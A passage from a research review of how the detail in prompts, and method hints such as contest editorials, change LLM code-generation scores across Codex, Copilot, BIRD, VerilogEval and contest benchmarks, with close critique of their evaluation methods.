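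The 81% is therefore the share of course questions that Codex solved with at least one of up to about six prompts, where prompting stopped once an answer matched the key. This makes it closer to pass@6 than to pass@1. The number is meaningful, but a user who doesn't know the answer, such as a student in an exam, can't reproduce it. The repeated attempts also make the rise from 71% to 81% hard to interpret. A solved example can demonstrate a method, but each one also gave Codex another try, and Codex might have solved some of the questions after any five changes of wording.

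The 71% figure may have a milder form of the same problem. Codex received some questions unchanged, some with "using SymPy" added, and others with a longer addition, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among these. If the researchers chose the wording after seeing which version worked, the answer key influenced this figure too.

### Right numbers from wrong programs

Most of these questions have a single answer, often a simple number like ½. An answer of this kind is a weak test, because a program can reach it by a route that has nothing to do with the question. Tang and colleagues give an example about a woman who is pregnant with twin boys. One third of all twins are identical, identical twins always have the same sex, and the question asks for the probability that these twins are identical. Both being boys has a chance of ½ for identical twins and ¼ for fraternal ones, so the answer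 is

$$\frac{\frac13\cdot\frac12}{\frac13\cdot\frac12+\frac23\cdot\frac14}=\frac12$$

Codex's program also produced about 0.5. But it assumed that identical and fraternal twins are equally common, ignored that both twins were boys, and estimated how often twins are fraternal. Tang and colleagues noticed this because they read the programs as well as checking the answers.

They didn't catch every case. One of their solved questions describes a bag holding one marble, which is equally likely to be green or blue. Someone adds a green marble, then draws a marble at random and gets a green one. The question asks for the chance that the remaining marble is green. The program puts two green marbles and one blue one in the bag and counts how often a random draw is green. This gives ⅔, which is also the correct answer to the question. In another question, two equally good players compete until one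 is two games ahead, so by symmetry each wins half the time. The program counts how often one player wins two games out of two, and the listed answer is 0.25.

The question about shared birthdays shows a different problem. It asks how many people a class needs before two of them are more likely than not to share a birthday, and the well-known answer is 23. Codex's program defines a function for the probability and calls it with 23 as the input instead of searching for the number, so the answer must have come from Codex's training data. Tang and colleagues wrote some new questions to check for memorisation, and Drori and Verma included the Columbia course because its questions weren't online. These are sensible precautions against memorisation of particular questions, but they don't rule out template completion, since a new question about a determinant or a pair of dice still calls for a very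 familiar program.

Some of the programs that Drori and Verma list as successes could not have produced the stated answer. One was meant to print the dimension of a matrix's left null space, which is 3, but prints the matrix's rank, which is 1. Another was meant to compute the fourth power of a matrix but raises each entry to the fourth power. Even with the rules spelled out in the determinant prompt, Codex wrote `-1**4`, which Python reads as −(1⁴), so the program gives −0.5 instead of 0.5 for the determinant of −A.

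The paper by Drori and colleagues contains similar cases. One question is how fast a sphere's volume is growing when its diameter is 80 mm and its radius is growing by 4 mm per second. The rate is 4πr² times 4 with r = 40, which is 25,600π. Codex's program used 80 as the radius, which made the result four times too large, but it also left out the growth rate, which made it four times too small, so the errors cancelled. For an ellipse with its centre at (1, 2), the program produced an equation centred on the origin, yet the paper lists the correct equation as the program's output and the question as solved automatically. Davis found a program that calls SymPy to find the limit of a series, ignores the result and ends with the sentence "The series converges."

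A success rate that includes such answers overstates how often the model used a working method, with or without a hint. This problem is less common in programming exercises because their tests usually run one program on several inputs, and two errors that cancel for one input are unlikely to cancel for all of them.

### Copilot on introductory exercises

In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2023) tested GitHub's coding assistant, which then ran on Codex, on 166 Python exercises from CodeCheck, a public practice site. The exercises averaged 5.1 tests each. In July 2022, two of the researchers pasted in every exercise as written and accepted Copilot's first suggestion. When a program failed, they deleted it, looked at the failing tests, and added comments that clarified the problem or gave a strategy for solving it. They never edited the code, and stopped when all the tests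 passed or they could think of no obvious clarification.

| Outcome | Exercises | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solved as written | 79 | 48% |
| Solved after rewording | 53 | 32% |
| Never solved | 34 | 20% |

One of the exercises that needed rewording was to write a function that moves all negative numbers in a list to the front and all positive numbers to the back, keeping each group in its original order. For the list `[3, -1, 4, -2]`, the result should be `[-1, -2, 3, 4]`. Copilot's first program swapped only the first positive number with the first negative one, which would give `[-1, 3, 4, -2]`. The researchers then added comments telling Copilot to move the negative numbers to a list called `negative_list` and the positive ones to `positive_list`, then combine the two. Copilot wrote a loop that does this, and the program passed every test.

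The original description already made clear what the function should return, except where a zero belongs, and the comments don't settle that. (The program treats zero as positive, which the tests happened to allow.) So the comments look like a real method hint. They name the two lists and give every step except the loop, so Copilot had to write code that puts items in a list but didn't have to work out how to solve the problem.

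Other successes are harder to classify. One exercise specifies a list of length n that repeats the numbers from 0 to k − 1, but its tests require n full repetitions, a list of length k × n. Denny and colleagues added a line saying to generate the numbers from 0 to k − 1 and then repeat them n times. Copilot then solved the exercise, but the line had corrected the specification as well as given the method. They conclude that they solved more than half of the failed exercises by adding "explicit algorithmic hints", but their procedure also allowed clarifications, and their total of 53 successes doesn't separate the two. They also observe that additions resembling pseudocode, a step-by-step outline in ordinary words, tended to work best.

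Adding lines to the prompt didn't always help. In one of the unsolved exercises, the function should return a list with 1 once, 2 twice, 3 three times and so on up to n. The researchers added four lines saying that the list should begin with 1, then contain 2 twice, then 3 three times, and end with n repeated n times, but Copilot still failed. Denny and colleagues suggest that the prompt had become too long, which is plausible, since Chen and colleagues had found that Codex's performance fell sharply as chains of instructions grew. But the added lines only describe the desired list again. The researchers didn't try a method hint, such as "for each i from 1 to n, add i to the list i times".

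In another unsolved exercise, the function should swap the characters on either side of the first occurrence of a given character, so that "Hello-world" becomes "Hellw-oorld". This time the researchers spelled out a method: find the character's position, find its left and right neighbours, and swap them. Copilot failed on this and every other exercise that involved swapping neighbours. One possible reason is that Python strings can't be changed in place, so the program has to build a new string from pieces, and the added steps don't include this. As with the terse strategies that Liang and colleagues tested, a correct hint can omit the step that the model needs.

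The third researcher, who hadn't used Copilot in the study, sorted the 34 unsolved exercises by likely cause. Of these, 15 contained a concept Copilot never handled, such as swapping neighbours, and 11 had long prompts. In four more, the prompt never mentioned a case the solution had to cover, and in the last four the original wording was ambiguous. Denny and colleagues present these only as possible causes.

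### Rewording is also another attempt

All three Codex mathematics papers set the model's temperature to 0 when solving questions. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one. The same prompt then gives essentially the same program every time, so getting a different program requires changing the prompt. Each rewording therefore gave the model another attempt at the question as well as a possible hint.

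Temperature 0 can also make a small effect look large. Suppose that, with some randomness, a model would choose a bad method in 60% of attempts and a good one in 40%. At temperature 0, it may choose the bad method every time. If a few added words reverse those percentages, the observed result goes from certain failure to certain success. Yet the chance of choosing the good method has risen only by a factor of 1.5, so the hint provides about 0.6 bits of information.

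When Denny and colleagues returned to some exercises after several weeks, Copilot gave them different programs from the original ones. As an illustration, if each new suggestion had a 20% chance of being right without added comments, three more tries would solve about 42 of the 87 failed exercises. The researchers don't report how many rounds each exercise took, and without repeated attempts at the original wording, nobody can tell how many of the 53 successes came from the added comments.

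A fixed rule for editing would have helped with this. For example, the researchers could have decided in advance to add one sentence naming the main steps of the standard solution, and to try it a set number of times. Denny and colleagues acknowledge that their editing step was "not tightly specified". They left it open because the study was exploratory and they wanted to discover which approaches worked. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the 53 successes depend on the persistence and skill of two people.

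The people who edited the prompts also knew things that weren't in the exercises. In the exercise about repeated sequences, only someone who had seen the tests could have known that the description gave the wrong length. An editor who has seen the model's failed program can also warn the model against that particular mistake, which is different from naming a method. Hints written by someone who has seen neither the tests nor the model's output would avoid both problems.

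None of these reports compares the hint with an edit of about the same length that gives no method. For the exercise on negative numbers, such an edit could say that the list may contain any integers, that every number must appear in the result, and that the function should return a single list. If Copilot had succeeded as often with those sentences as with the instructions about two lists, the method would not have explained its success. Later experiments vary the level of detail in short prompts under tighter control.

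## Experiments that vary the detail of short programming prompts

The results in the Codex and Copilot reports depended on how persistently someone edited the prompts. Changing every prompt by a fixed rule removes that dependence. But a rule that makes prompts longer usually adds both requirements and instructions for meeting them, so it may still be unclear which helped.

### Forty-one prompts per problem

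Zi and colleagues applied a rule of this kind in an experiment called PartialOrderEval. They used HumanEval and 120 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. Half of the ParEval problems require serial code, and the rest require parallel code that uses OpenMP, a system for splitting a program's work among processor cores.

Each problem has 41 prompts. The shortest contains only the preamble and signature. The longest adds a step-by-step description of the solution, which is more than 400 words long for the inverse Fourier transform. The other 39 prompts omit detail from that description in one of three ways.

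| Way of removing detail | Levels | Prompts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Have a language model summarise the description | At most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words | 7 |
| Keep a random sample of paragraphs | 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% kept, four samples each | 16 |
| Blank out a block of consecutive sentences | 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% removed, at four positions each | 16 |

Zi and colleagues ran eight open models. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and four were from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote one program per prompt at temperature 0. All eight are much less capable than the models of 2026.

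On HumanEval, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.280 with the signature alone, 0.799 with a 50-word summary and 0.860 with a 100-word one. It also scored 0.860 with the full description, about the same as with HumanEval's original prompts (0.866). On the OpenMP problems, its score rose more slowly, from 0.483 with the signature alone to 0.800 with 200 words and 0.967 with the full description. With the original OpenMP prompts, it scored 0.667. On the serial problems, its score rose less, from 0.800 with the original prompts to 0.983 with full detail.

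More text didn't always help. On HumanEval, the 200-word summaries scored 0.921 and led to ten more solved problems than the full descriptions. The other two ways of removing detail produced similar curves, although they also damaged the text. In the one problem that Zi and colleagues print in full, the sampled paragraphs are out of order, and the heading "Step 3" appears above the text of step 4.

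Zi and colleagues asked whether models do badly on specialised tasks because they lack the knowledge or because the prompts lack detail. They found that, with enough detail, models can score higher on ParEval than on HumanEval. This result does not show what kind of detail made the difference.

### Detail taken from the solution

Zi and colleagues produced the full descriptions by showing GPT-4.1 the reference solution and asking it to describe the function "as a hint for how to implement it". The longer prompts contain the method as well as a fuller statement of the task, so at least part of the increase from 0.667 to 0.967 comes from telling the model how to solve the task.

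Even the short summaries can contain the method, as the ten-word one for the inverse Fourier transform does. In another OpenMP problem, the original prompt is a request for the running totals of a list, with an example. The 25-word summary contains instructions to divide the list into chunks, add up each chunk separately, and then correct the chunks using the totals of the earlier ones. This is the parallel algorithm, which a programmer who knows only the serial loop would have to work out. So the curves don't start with prompts that only specify the task and add the method later.

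Zi and colleagues required the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to reach a pass@1 of at least 0.8 with the full descriptions, and edited or regenerated 6 serial and 19 OpenMP descriptions to meet that threshold. The same model's high scores with full detail are therefore partly a result of this selection.

The repairs could account for the whole gain on the OpenMP problems. A score of 0.967 means the model solved 58 of the 60. If it had failed with all 19 descriptions before they were repaired, it would have solved only 39 to 41 problems with GPT-4.1's first drafts, compared with 40 from the original prompts. That assumption may be too harsh, since a description could miss the threshold and still work some of the time. But Zi and colleagues don't report the scores before the repairs or what the edits changed.

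The smaller models provide better evidence, because nobody repaired the prompts to suit them. With 80% of the paragraphs, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.429 on the OpenMP problems, up from 0.300 with the original prompts. Its score rose from 0.517 to 0.637 on the serial problems but fell from 0.659 to 0.587 on HumanEval. So detailed descriptions probably help on ParEval, though perhaps by less than 30 points.

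### Which details grew more common

Zi and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 label the kinds of information in each summary. Special cases, step-by-step breakdowns and rules about inputs and outputs became much more common as the summaries grew, while named algorithms and data structures increased less. In the abstract, the researchers call the first three "the key drivers" of the improvement, but in the body of the paper they say only that these might be influential.

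The counts can't establish which kinds of detail help a model succeed. They mainly reflect what the summarizing model left out when it had little space. Ten words are enough to name an algorithm but not to explain what happens with an empty list. If most short summaries already name the algorithm, that kind of detail can't become much more common in longer ones, however useful it is. Success also rises with length, so any kind of detail that becomes more common in longer summaries will correlate with success, whether or not it helps. Zi and colleagues suggest removing each kind separately, which would test its effect directly. The group of details that grew most also includes step-by-step breakdowns, which are method hints as well, so it isn't all specification.

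### Removing one requirement

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, altered each original prompt in three separate ways: deleting one requirement, replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, or adding typing and formatting errors. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on HumanEval and on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

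Deleting a requirement lowered pass@1 by an average of 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. A likely reason is that LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their information across the description, constraints, input format and worked examples, while a HumanEval prompt has only a short description and perhaps an example. One HumanEval task, for example, is to write a function that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. The altered prompt leaves out where in the list the number goes.

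This experiment mostly measures the effect of specification, since the deleted sentences set limits, orderings, special cases or output formats. The average drop on LiveCodeBench was small, but GPT-5-mini, which had the highest score on the original problems, fell the most, from 52.5% to 48.5%.

Vaguer wording lowered scores by an average of 7.1 points on HumanEval and 0.2 on LiveCodeBench. Some of the HumanEval drop came from renaming functions and their inputs, which can remove a hint. Claude Sonnet 4's score did not fall when only the description changed, but it fell 7.3 points when the function was renamed as well.

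When Akli and colleagues deleted a requirement from LiveCodeBench prompts, each model failed an average of 38.7 problems that it had solved, but solved 29.4 that it had failed. In one of the newly solved problems, a traveller has to visit every city in a road network that has no loops. The shortest trip is twice the total length of the roads, minus the length of the longest path. The model's first program subtracted the longest single road instead, which gave 14 on the sample input instead of 11. After the line limiting road lengths to 10⁹ was deleted, the model used the correct formula.

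They think the limit, together with a warning about overflow, cued a memorised shortcut. They examined 54 problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion, and attributed the original failure to a constraint that suggested a wrong algorithm in 19 cases and to one that suggested the wrong way to read the input in 21. If they are right, part of a specification can act as a misleading hint about which method to use.

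However, each model wrote only one program per prompt, and almost any change to a prompt can turn some failures into successes. Akli and colleagues cite the problems that improved for several models as evidence against chance, but this overlap is weak evidence that particular sentences mislead models. With deleted requirements, 27 problems improved for at least two models, compared with about 31 expected if each model's improvements had fallen on random problems. With vaguer wording, 69 did, compared with about 58 expected by chance. Akli and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes. Running each pair of prompts many times would be a good start.

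### Prompts rewritten until the tests passed

In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) added information to prompts that had failed. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini, Python tasks from HumanEval+ and two other benchmarks, and kept the tasks that a model failed ten times in a row. They then gave the model the test errors and up to five rounds to fix its program. If it succeeded, it used the working program and the earlier errors to rewrite the prompt. They counted a rewritten prompt as successful if at least one of ten new programs passed.

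Of the 2,369 pairs of a model and a task it had always failed, 690 ended with a successful prompt. The researchers read 627 rewritten prompts and sorted the additions into ten groups. The table below shows the six most common groups and the kind of information each mostly supplies.

| Addition | Share of prompts | Specification or method |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic details | 57% | Both |
| Input and output format | 44% | Specification |
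| More examples | 24% | Specification |
| Conditions that the result must satisfy | 23% | Specification |
| Libraries and what to use them for | 19% | Mostly method |
| Exceptions and error messages | 12% | Specification |

Midolo and colleagues include definitions and formulas under "algorithmic details", so the 57% figure doesn't necessarily mean that most of the failed prompts needed a method. One of their examples is an instruction to count a number's divisors by checking only up to its square root, which is a method hint. Another defines the Jacobsthal numbers, a sequence in which each number is the previous one plus twice the one before that. A program that uses a different definition gives wrong answers, so this addition is part of the specification, even though it also makes the program easy to write.

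The shares add up to nearly 200%, so a typical prompt received about two kinds of addition. The study didn't test them separately, so it can't show which one made the program pass, and the shares would include any additions that made no difference.

The rewritten prompts also had an advantage over an ordinary user's prompt, because the model wrote them after seeing the test errors. In one task, the original prompt is to write a decimal number in binary, with no instructions for negative numbers, and the new version adds that they should have a minus sign in front. Midolo and colleagues excluded prompts with requirements that could only have come from the tests, but such requirements are hard to identify.

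### Database questions that come with notes

In some benchmarks, the standard prompt supplies part of the solution. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions about 95 databases. The model has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the usual language for retrieving data from a database. The query counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. Many questions come with a note, called "evidence", containing outside knowledge used to write the reference query.

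The notes made a large difference on the test set:

| | Correct without notes | Correct with notes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.77% | 39.30% | 12.53 |
| Claude 2 | 34.60% | 49.02% | 14.42 |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% | 20.01 |
| People | 72.37% | 92.96% | 20.59 |

People gained slightly more from the notes than GPT-4 did, which suggests that the notes supply information missing from the questions and don't just make up for a weakness of the models. Li and colleagues report that 70.1% of the questions depend on knowing what database values mean. For example, a bank's database records "weekly issuance" of account statements under the Czech words "POPLATEK TYDNE". A query that searches for the wrong words returns the wrong accounts, so a note explaining the stored words is part of the specification.

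Other notes contain part of the answer. In *DIVER*, Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the highest rate of eligibility for free school meals in a Californian county. The note defines the rate as one column divided by another, and the reference query contains the same division. The definition belongs to the specification, but the model can copy it straight into the query. Nan and colleagues call such overlap answer leakage.

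They also separated notes about database values from notes about SQL functions and formulas. The notes on functions and formulas helped only when the model also had correct notes on values. This division is a useful step towards testing specification and method separately, although a formula can belong to either.

Some of the missing information is in the database itself. In *SEED*, Yun and Lee (2025) built a system that reads the database's structure, description files and sample values and then writes its own notes. The table shows results on BIRD's development set for two existing query-writing systems.

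| System | No notes | BIRD's notes | Best machine-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-15B | 44.39% | 55.35% | 57.69% |
| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | 54.50% | 65.78% | 58.28% |

The machine-written notes helped CodeS more than BIRD's own notes did, but gave RSL-SQL only about a third of the gain. A model's score without notes therefore depends partly on whether it can inspect the database before writing the query.

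How much a model relies on the notes also depends on its training. Nan and colleagues trained one version of the smaller CodeS-7B with BIRD's notes and another without. When they removed the leaked information, the score of the version trained with notes fell from 57.17% to 41.72%, while the other's barely changed, from 45.24% to 44.98%. So a large gain from notes can mean that the model learned to rely on them.

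Researchers have found many errors in BIRD. Of the 1,534 questions in the development set, Yun and Lee found 148 without a note and 105 with a wrong one. Correcting the wrong notes raised CodeS-15B's score on those 105 questions from 44.76% to 54.29%. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 development examples. *SALUS* (2026), which uses a slightly different version of the set, lists 134 wrong reference queries but only 3 wrong notes. An example in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) has a note that equates K-12 with grades 1 to 12, omitting kindergarten. If the reference query contains the same mistake, a model that follows the note will score better than one that interprets the question correctly.

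The best systems now reach about 80% on BIRD, according to *BIRD-History* (2026). Nan and colleagues found that only 5 of the 52 methods on the leaderboard reported a score achieved without notes, and the best of those 5 ranked 33rd. Most published BIRD scores therefore measure how well a system writes a query after someone has explained the database to it.

### Hardware descriptions written from the code

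Liu, Pinckney and colleagues (2023), in *VerilogEval*, made two sets of prompts for the same exercises in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. People wrote one set by adapting 156 problem statements from a teaching website. GPT-3.5 generated the other by describing the solution code. Liu and colleagues asked it for a high-level explanation, but the descriptions often follow the code line by line.

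In one exercise, the human-written prompt gives a state diagram and asks for the logic that produces two signals, Y1 and Y3. The model has to derive each formula from the diagram. The machine-written prompt defines Y1 as the logical AND of a particular input bit and the signal w, and also gives the formula for Y3, so the model only has to translate the formulas into Verilog.

GPT-4 solved 43.5% of the problems with human-written descriptions and 60.0% with machine-written ones, according to *Revisiting VerilogEval* (2024). The machine-written set covers only 143 of the 156 problems, because Liu and colleagues kept a description only if a model had written a correct program from it. If GPT-4 failed all 13 missing problems with the human-written descriptions, leaving them out would raise that score to about 47.5%, so they explain at most 4 of the 16.5 points. The rest could come from the method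 added in the machine-written descriptions, from keeping only descriptions that had already worked, or from state diagrams and tables being hard to read as text.

The descriptions written by people also contain some implementation details. One lists the gates in a circuit and how to connect them, but the exercise asks for that wiring, so listing it is part of specifying the task.

The gap on VerilogEval is weak evidence about current systems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports an average of 97.2% on the human-written set for a multi-agent system that tests and revises its code. These are the harder descriptions, so supplying the method could improve the score only slightly.

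### What students leave out

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between missing information and poor wording. It studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's signature and a few tests, then wrote a description, which Codex used to generate the program. If the program failed, they could edit the description and try again.

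One function calculates a grocery bill with sales tax. A student's first prompt explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add the results and apply the tax. For one test input, that calculation gives 15.4401, but the expected result was 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the program generated from the revised prompt passed.

For 33 such tasks, experienced teachers listed the information, or "clues", that a prompt should contain. The program passed 90% of the time when a student's last prompt included every clue, and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. Newer models also did worse on incomplete prompts. GPT-4o scored 86% on the complete prompts and 46% on the incomplete ones.

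Lucchetti and colleagues replaced terms in 953 prompts and generated 200 programs for each version. Replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones did not reliably improve results. Replacing standard terms with unusual ones sometimes made results worse, especially when the new term changed the meaning. For example, calling a list a "set" lowered success for all three models tested, as did asking the program to "print" a result instead of returning it.

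Students often reworded a failed prompt when they needed to add information to it. Students whose edits led back to an output they had already seen eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for students who avoided such loops. Most edits in these loops only reworded or adjusted existing clues, and 90% involved prompts with missing clues.

The evidence on wording is stronger than the evidence on missing information, because the researchers changed the wording of prompts but didn't add missing clues to failed ones. The difference between 90% and 29% is therefore a correlation. Students who understood a task better may have both included more clues and written clearer prompts. The teachers also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which makes a link with success more likely. Still, the grocery example is hard to explain by anything other than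 missing information, since the second prompt repeats the first and adds only the rounding rule.

The clues mix specification with method. Rounding is a requirement, but "multiply price by quantity" both defines the bill and describes how to calculate it. In beginners' exercises, a full description of what the function returns often covers most of the program. Lucchetti and colleagues therefore show that beginners need to give more information, but not that they need to supply an algorithm.

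### Designs that can separate the two

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several ingredients, can measure the effect of each one. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* ran one on 221 functions from real Python projects. It first cut each description down to the function's purpose. It then added or left out five ingredients, making 32 prompts per function: the signature, two input-output examples, a list of packages, a persona ("a software developer") and an instruction to think step by step.

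Adding only the signature or only the examples significantly improved correctness, while combining ingredients did no better. Both mainly specify what the function should accept and return. None of the five ingredients names an algorithm or lists the steps of a solution. The package list comes closest, but it includes everything the surrounding file imports. The design could separate the effect of specifying the task from the effect of suggesting a method, but this experiment didn't test a real method hint.

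General instructions are a useful comparison because they lengthen a prompt without adding facts about the task. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested five sets of such instructions across 360 combinations of models and settings. The longest set tells the model to handle enough special cases "to pass all potential unit tests" but doesn't name any. Correctness didn't rise steadily as they added rules, so length alone is less likely to explain the gains on ParEval.

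PartialOrderEval, the rewritten prompts of Midolo and colleagues, and the two versions of VerilogEval don't separate the effect of specifying the task from the effect of explaining how to solve it, because the model that wrote the added text was given a correct program. BIRD's notes and the students' clues also mix the two, but because a single sentence can contain both a definition of the answer and a method for computing it. Deleting one requirement from an otherwise unchanged prompt isolates the effect of specification better, as long as the requirement doesn't also suggest an algorithm.

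Measuring a hint gain requires adding only a method to a specification that is already complete, and none of these experiments does that. Contest problems suit this comparison well because their statements are meant to be complete and the problem setters often publish the method separately.

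## Contest problems with the algorithm supplied

A contest problem statement gives the input format, size limits, time limit and a few examples, but leaves out the algorithm, since the contest mainly tests whether contestants can find one. Afterwards, the organisers usually write an editorial that explains the solution in words. Researchers can measure the hint gain by comparing a model's success rate with and without the editorial in the prompt.

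Dependency Flood, from a 2025 course exam at the National University of Singapore, is a typical problem. A university has up to 200,000 courses. Students can take any number of them in one semester, but they must be able to finish them all within K semesters, where K is at most 100. The program receives up to 200,000 requests to add a rule that one course must come before another. It must accept each rule that would still let students finish in time and reject the rest. For example, if K is 2 and course 1 must already come before course 2, the program must reject a rule putting course 2 before course 3, because the three courses would take three semesters.

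The obvious program searches for the longest chain again after every request, which could take tens of billions of steps. The editorial's method stores two numbers for each course i instead. One, $f_i$, is the number of rules in the longest chain that ends at the course, and the other, $b_i$, is the number in the longest chain that starts there. A new rule putting u before v is acceptable exactly when

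$$f_u+b_v+1<K$$

After accepting a rule, the program updates only the courses whose numbers have grown. The numbers never fall and never exceed K − 1, so each can change at most K − 1 times, which keeps the total work small. Neither the update method nor this limit is given in the problem statement.

### The editorial experiment

*Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) used this problem and 82 others to measure how much being given the method helps a model. The problems come from three Singapore exams and four Asian rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams. Each came with its full official tests and an editorial by someone who had set or tested the problem. To reduce contamination, the researchers avoided contests hosted on the major public sites, and the Singapore editorials had never been public.

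Nineteen models wrote C++ programs under three conditions. In the first, the model received only the problem statement. In the second, it wrote its own editorial and then a program based on it. In the third, it received the expert's editorial. Each model had one attempt at each problem under each condition. The table shows the average and the results for a selection of models.

| | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
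|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

All 19 models scored higher with the expert's editorial than without it, by an average of 14.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, from 14 solved problems to 40. GPT-5 went from 56 to 69, so it still failed 14 problems after an expert had explained the solution. The weakest models gained little, probably because they could rarely turn a contest algorithm into a working program.

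Hadhoud and colleagues also split each contest's problems into thirds by how many human teams had solved them. On the hardest third, the average score was 8.0% without an editorial, 6.5% with the model's own and 16.5% with the expert's. GPT-5 solved 11 of these 29 problems without an editorial and 18 with the expert's. The expert's editorial raised the average score by 8.5 percentage points on the hardest third and by 18.6 on the easiest, from 41.3% to 59.9%. The relative gain was larger on the hardest third, where the score roughly doubled, than on the easiest, where it rose by less than half.

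### When models write their own editorials

The models' own editorials, which added no outside information, made no difference on average. GPT-OSS-120B solved eight fewer problems with them, and Claude Opus 4 solved seven more.

An experienced contestant with a medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) checked 22 editorials that GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 had written for one exam. The contestant didn't know which model had written which. Fifteen editorials described a correct and fast enough algorithm, and 12 of those led to a program that passed. None of the other seven led to a passing program, so an incorrect or too slow algorithm accounts for seven of the ten failures.

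Some of the bad methods were close to good ones. GPT-5's editorial for Dependency Flood tracked the chains leading up to each course but not the chains starting from it, so it computed f but not b. The contestant judged that minor edits would have fixed it. One of the three failures with a correct method was clearly due to bad implementation. DeepSeek R1 described the official algorithm for the problem Keep the Ordering, but its program ran out of time because it converted numbers to text at every check.

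Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, also tested planning before coding, using 315 problems from Codeforces. They asked two models either for code alone or for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof followed by code. GPT-4o's score fell from 46.0% to 36.8% with the plan and proof, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 62.2% to 63.5%. This is weak evidence about planning. The reply had to fit into 2,048 tokens, so a long proof left less room for the program, and the number of Claude's programs with invalid syntax rose from 9 to 31. Each program was also run on at most three tests.

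Unlike the other models in the editorial experiment, DeepSeek R1 did slightly better with its own editorials than with the experts'. The overall difference is only two problems, but the differences at each level of difficulty are larger.

| DeepSeek R1 | Problems | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 26 | 16 | 23 | 17 |
| Middle third | 28 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
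| Hardest third | 29 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The advantage of R1's own editorials came entirely from the easiest third of the problems. On the middle third, where the method is harder to find, the experts' editorials helped more. So the result doesn't suggest that R1 understood the problems better than the experts did.

R1's own editorials also raised its total from 24 problems to 38. One likely reason is that R1 reasons at length before it answers, and writing an editorial gave it a second round of reasoning. If so, its score without an editorial understates its ability to find methods. With the experts' editorials, R1 solved 36 problems, 12 more than with no editorial but two fewer than with its own. To measure hint gain fairly, researchers should give the model the same amount of reasoning with and without the hint.

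### Is an expert's editorial an upper bound?

Hadhoud and colleagues treat a model's score when given an expert's editorial as an estimate of the best it could do with correct reasoning, and they attribute every remaining failure to implementation. This is too strong, because an expert's editorial isn't necessarily the best explanation for a model.

Experts write editorials for other contestants and leave out what contestants already know. The expert editorial for a problem called Hungry Piplups uses a segment tree, a data structure for answering queries about ranges of a list, but describes the operation for merging its parts only as "like" merge sort. A reader who can't work out that operation is missing part of the method. GPT-5's own editorial for the same problem used a different procedure and explained it step by step. Across all 19 models, the model-written editorials were longer than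 the experts'.

The prompt may have made such gaps more harmful. It told the model to follow the editorial "exactly", but some editorials aren't a single set of instructions. The editorial for a problem about seating students gives two solutions and then warns about a wrong version of one. Another leaves the fastest solution as an exercise.

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Hadhoud and colleagues had several stronger models write editorials and three open models write programs from them. Every open model did at least as well with another model's editorial as with its own. In some cases it did better than with the expert's editorial, so the expert's editorial does not set an upper limit on performance.

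Some failures also had little to do with programming skill. Of the 4,731 replies in the experiment, 91 contained no usable C++. In some of these the model declined to solve the problem, and in others it stopped after the explanation or wrote in Python. The judging system counted them as compile errors. They make up only about 2% of replies, but most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they affect those two models' scores more.

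Other failures may have been slips that the model could fix. In a small follow-up, Hadhoud and colleagues had four open models write programs from their own editorials. They told each model only the verdict on its program, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded", and let it revise up to five times. Revising the program helped more than revising the editorial, although each revision also gave the model another attempt.

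Editorials can also help with implementation, so the hint gain overstates how often models fail because they can't find the method. For instance, the Dependency Flood editorial includes pseudocode for updating the stored numbers. A model that found the method by itself but would have made a mistake in the update could succeed because of the pseudocode.

The score with an expert's editorial is therefore better understood as a lower bound on how many solutions GPT-5 can implement. It implemented 69 of the 83 from these editorials, and fuller explanations might have raised that number. The 14 failures are a mixture of bad code, gaps in the explanation and possibly misread statements, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine how many there are of each.

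### Algorithm tags and ten-token ideas

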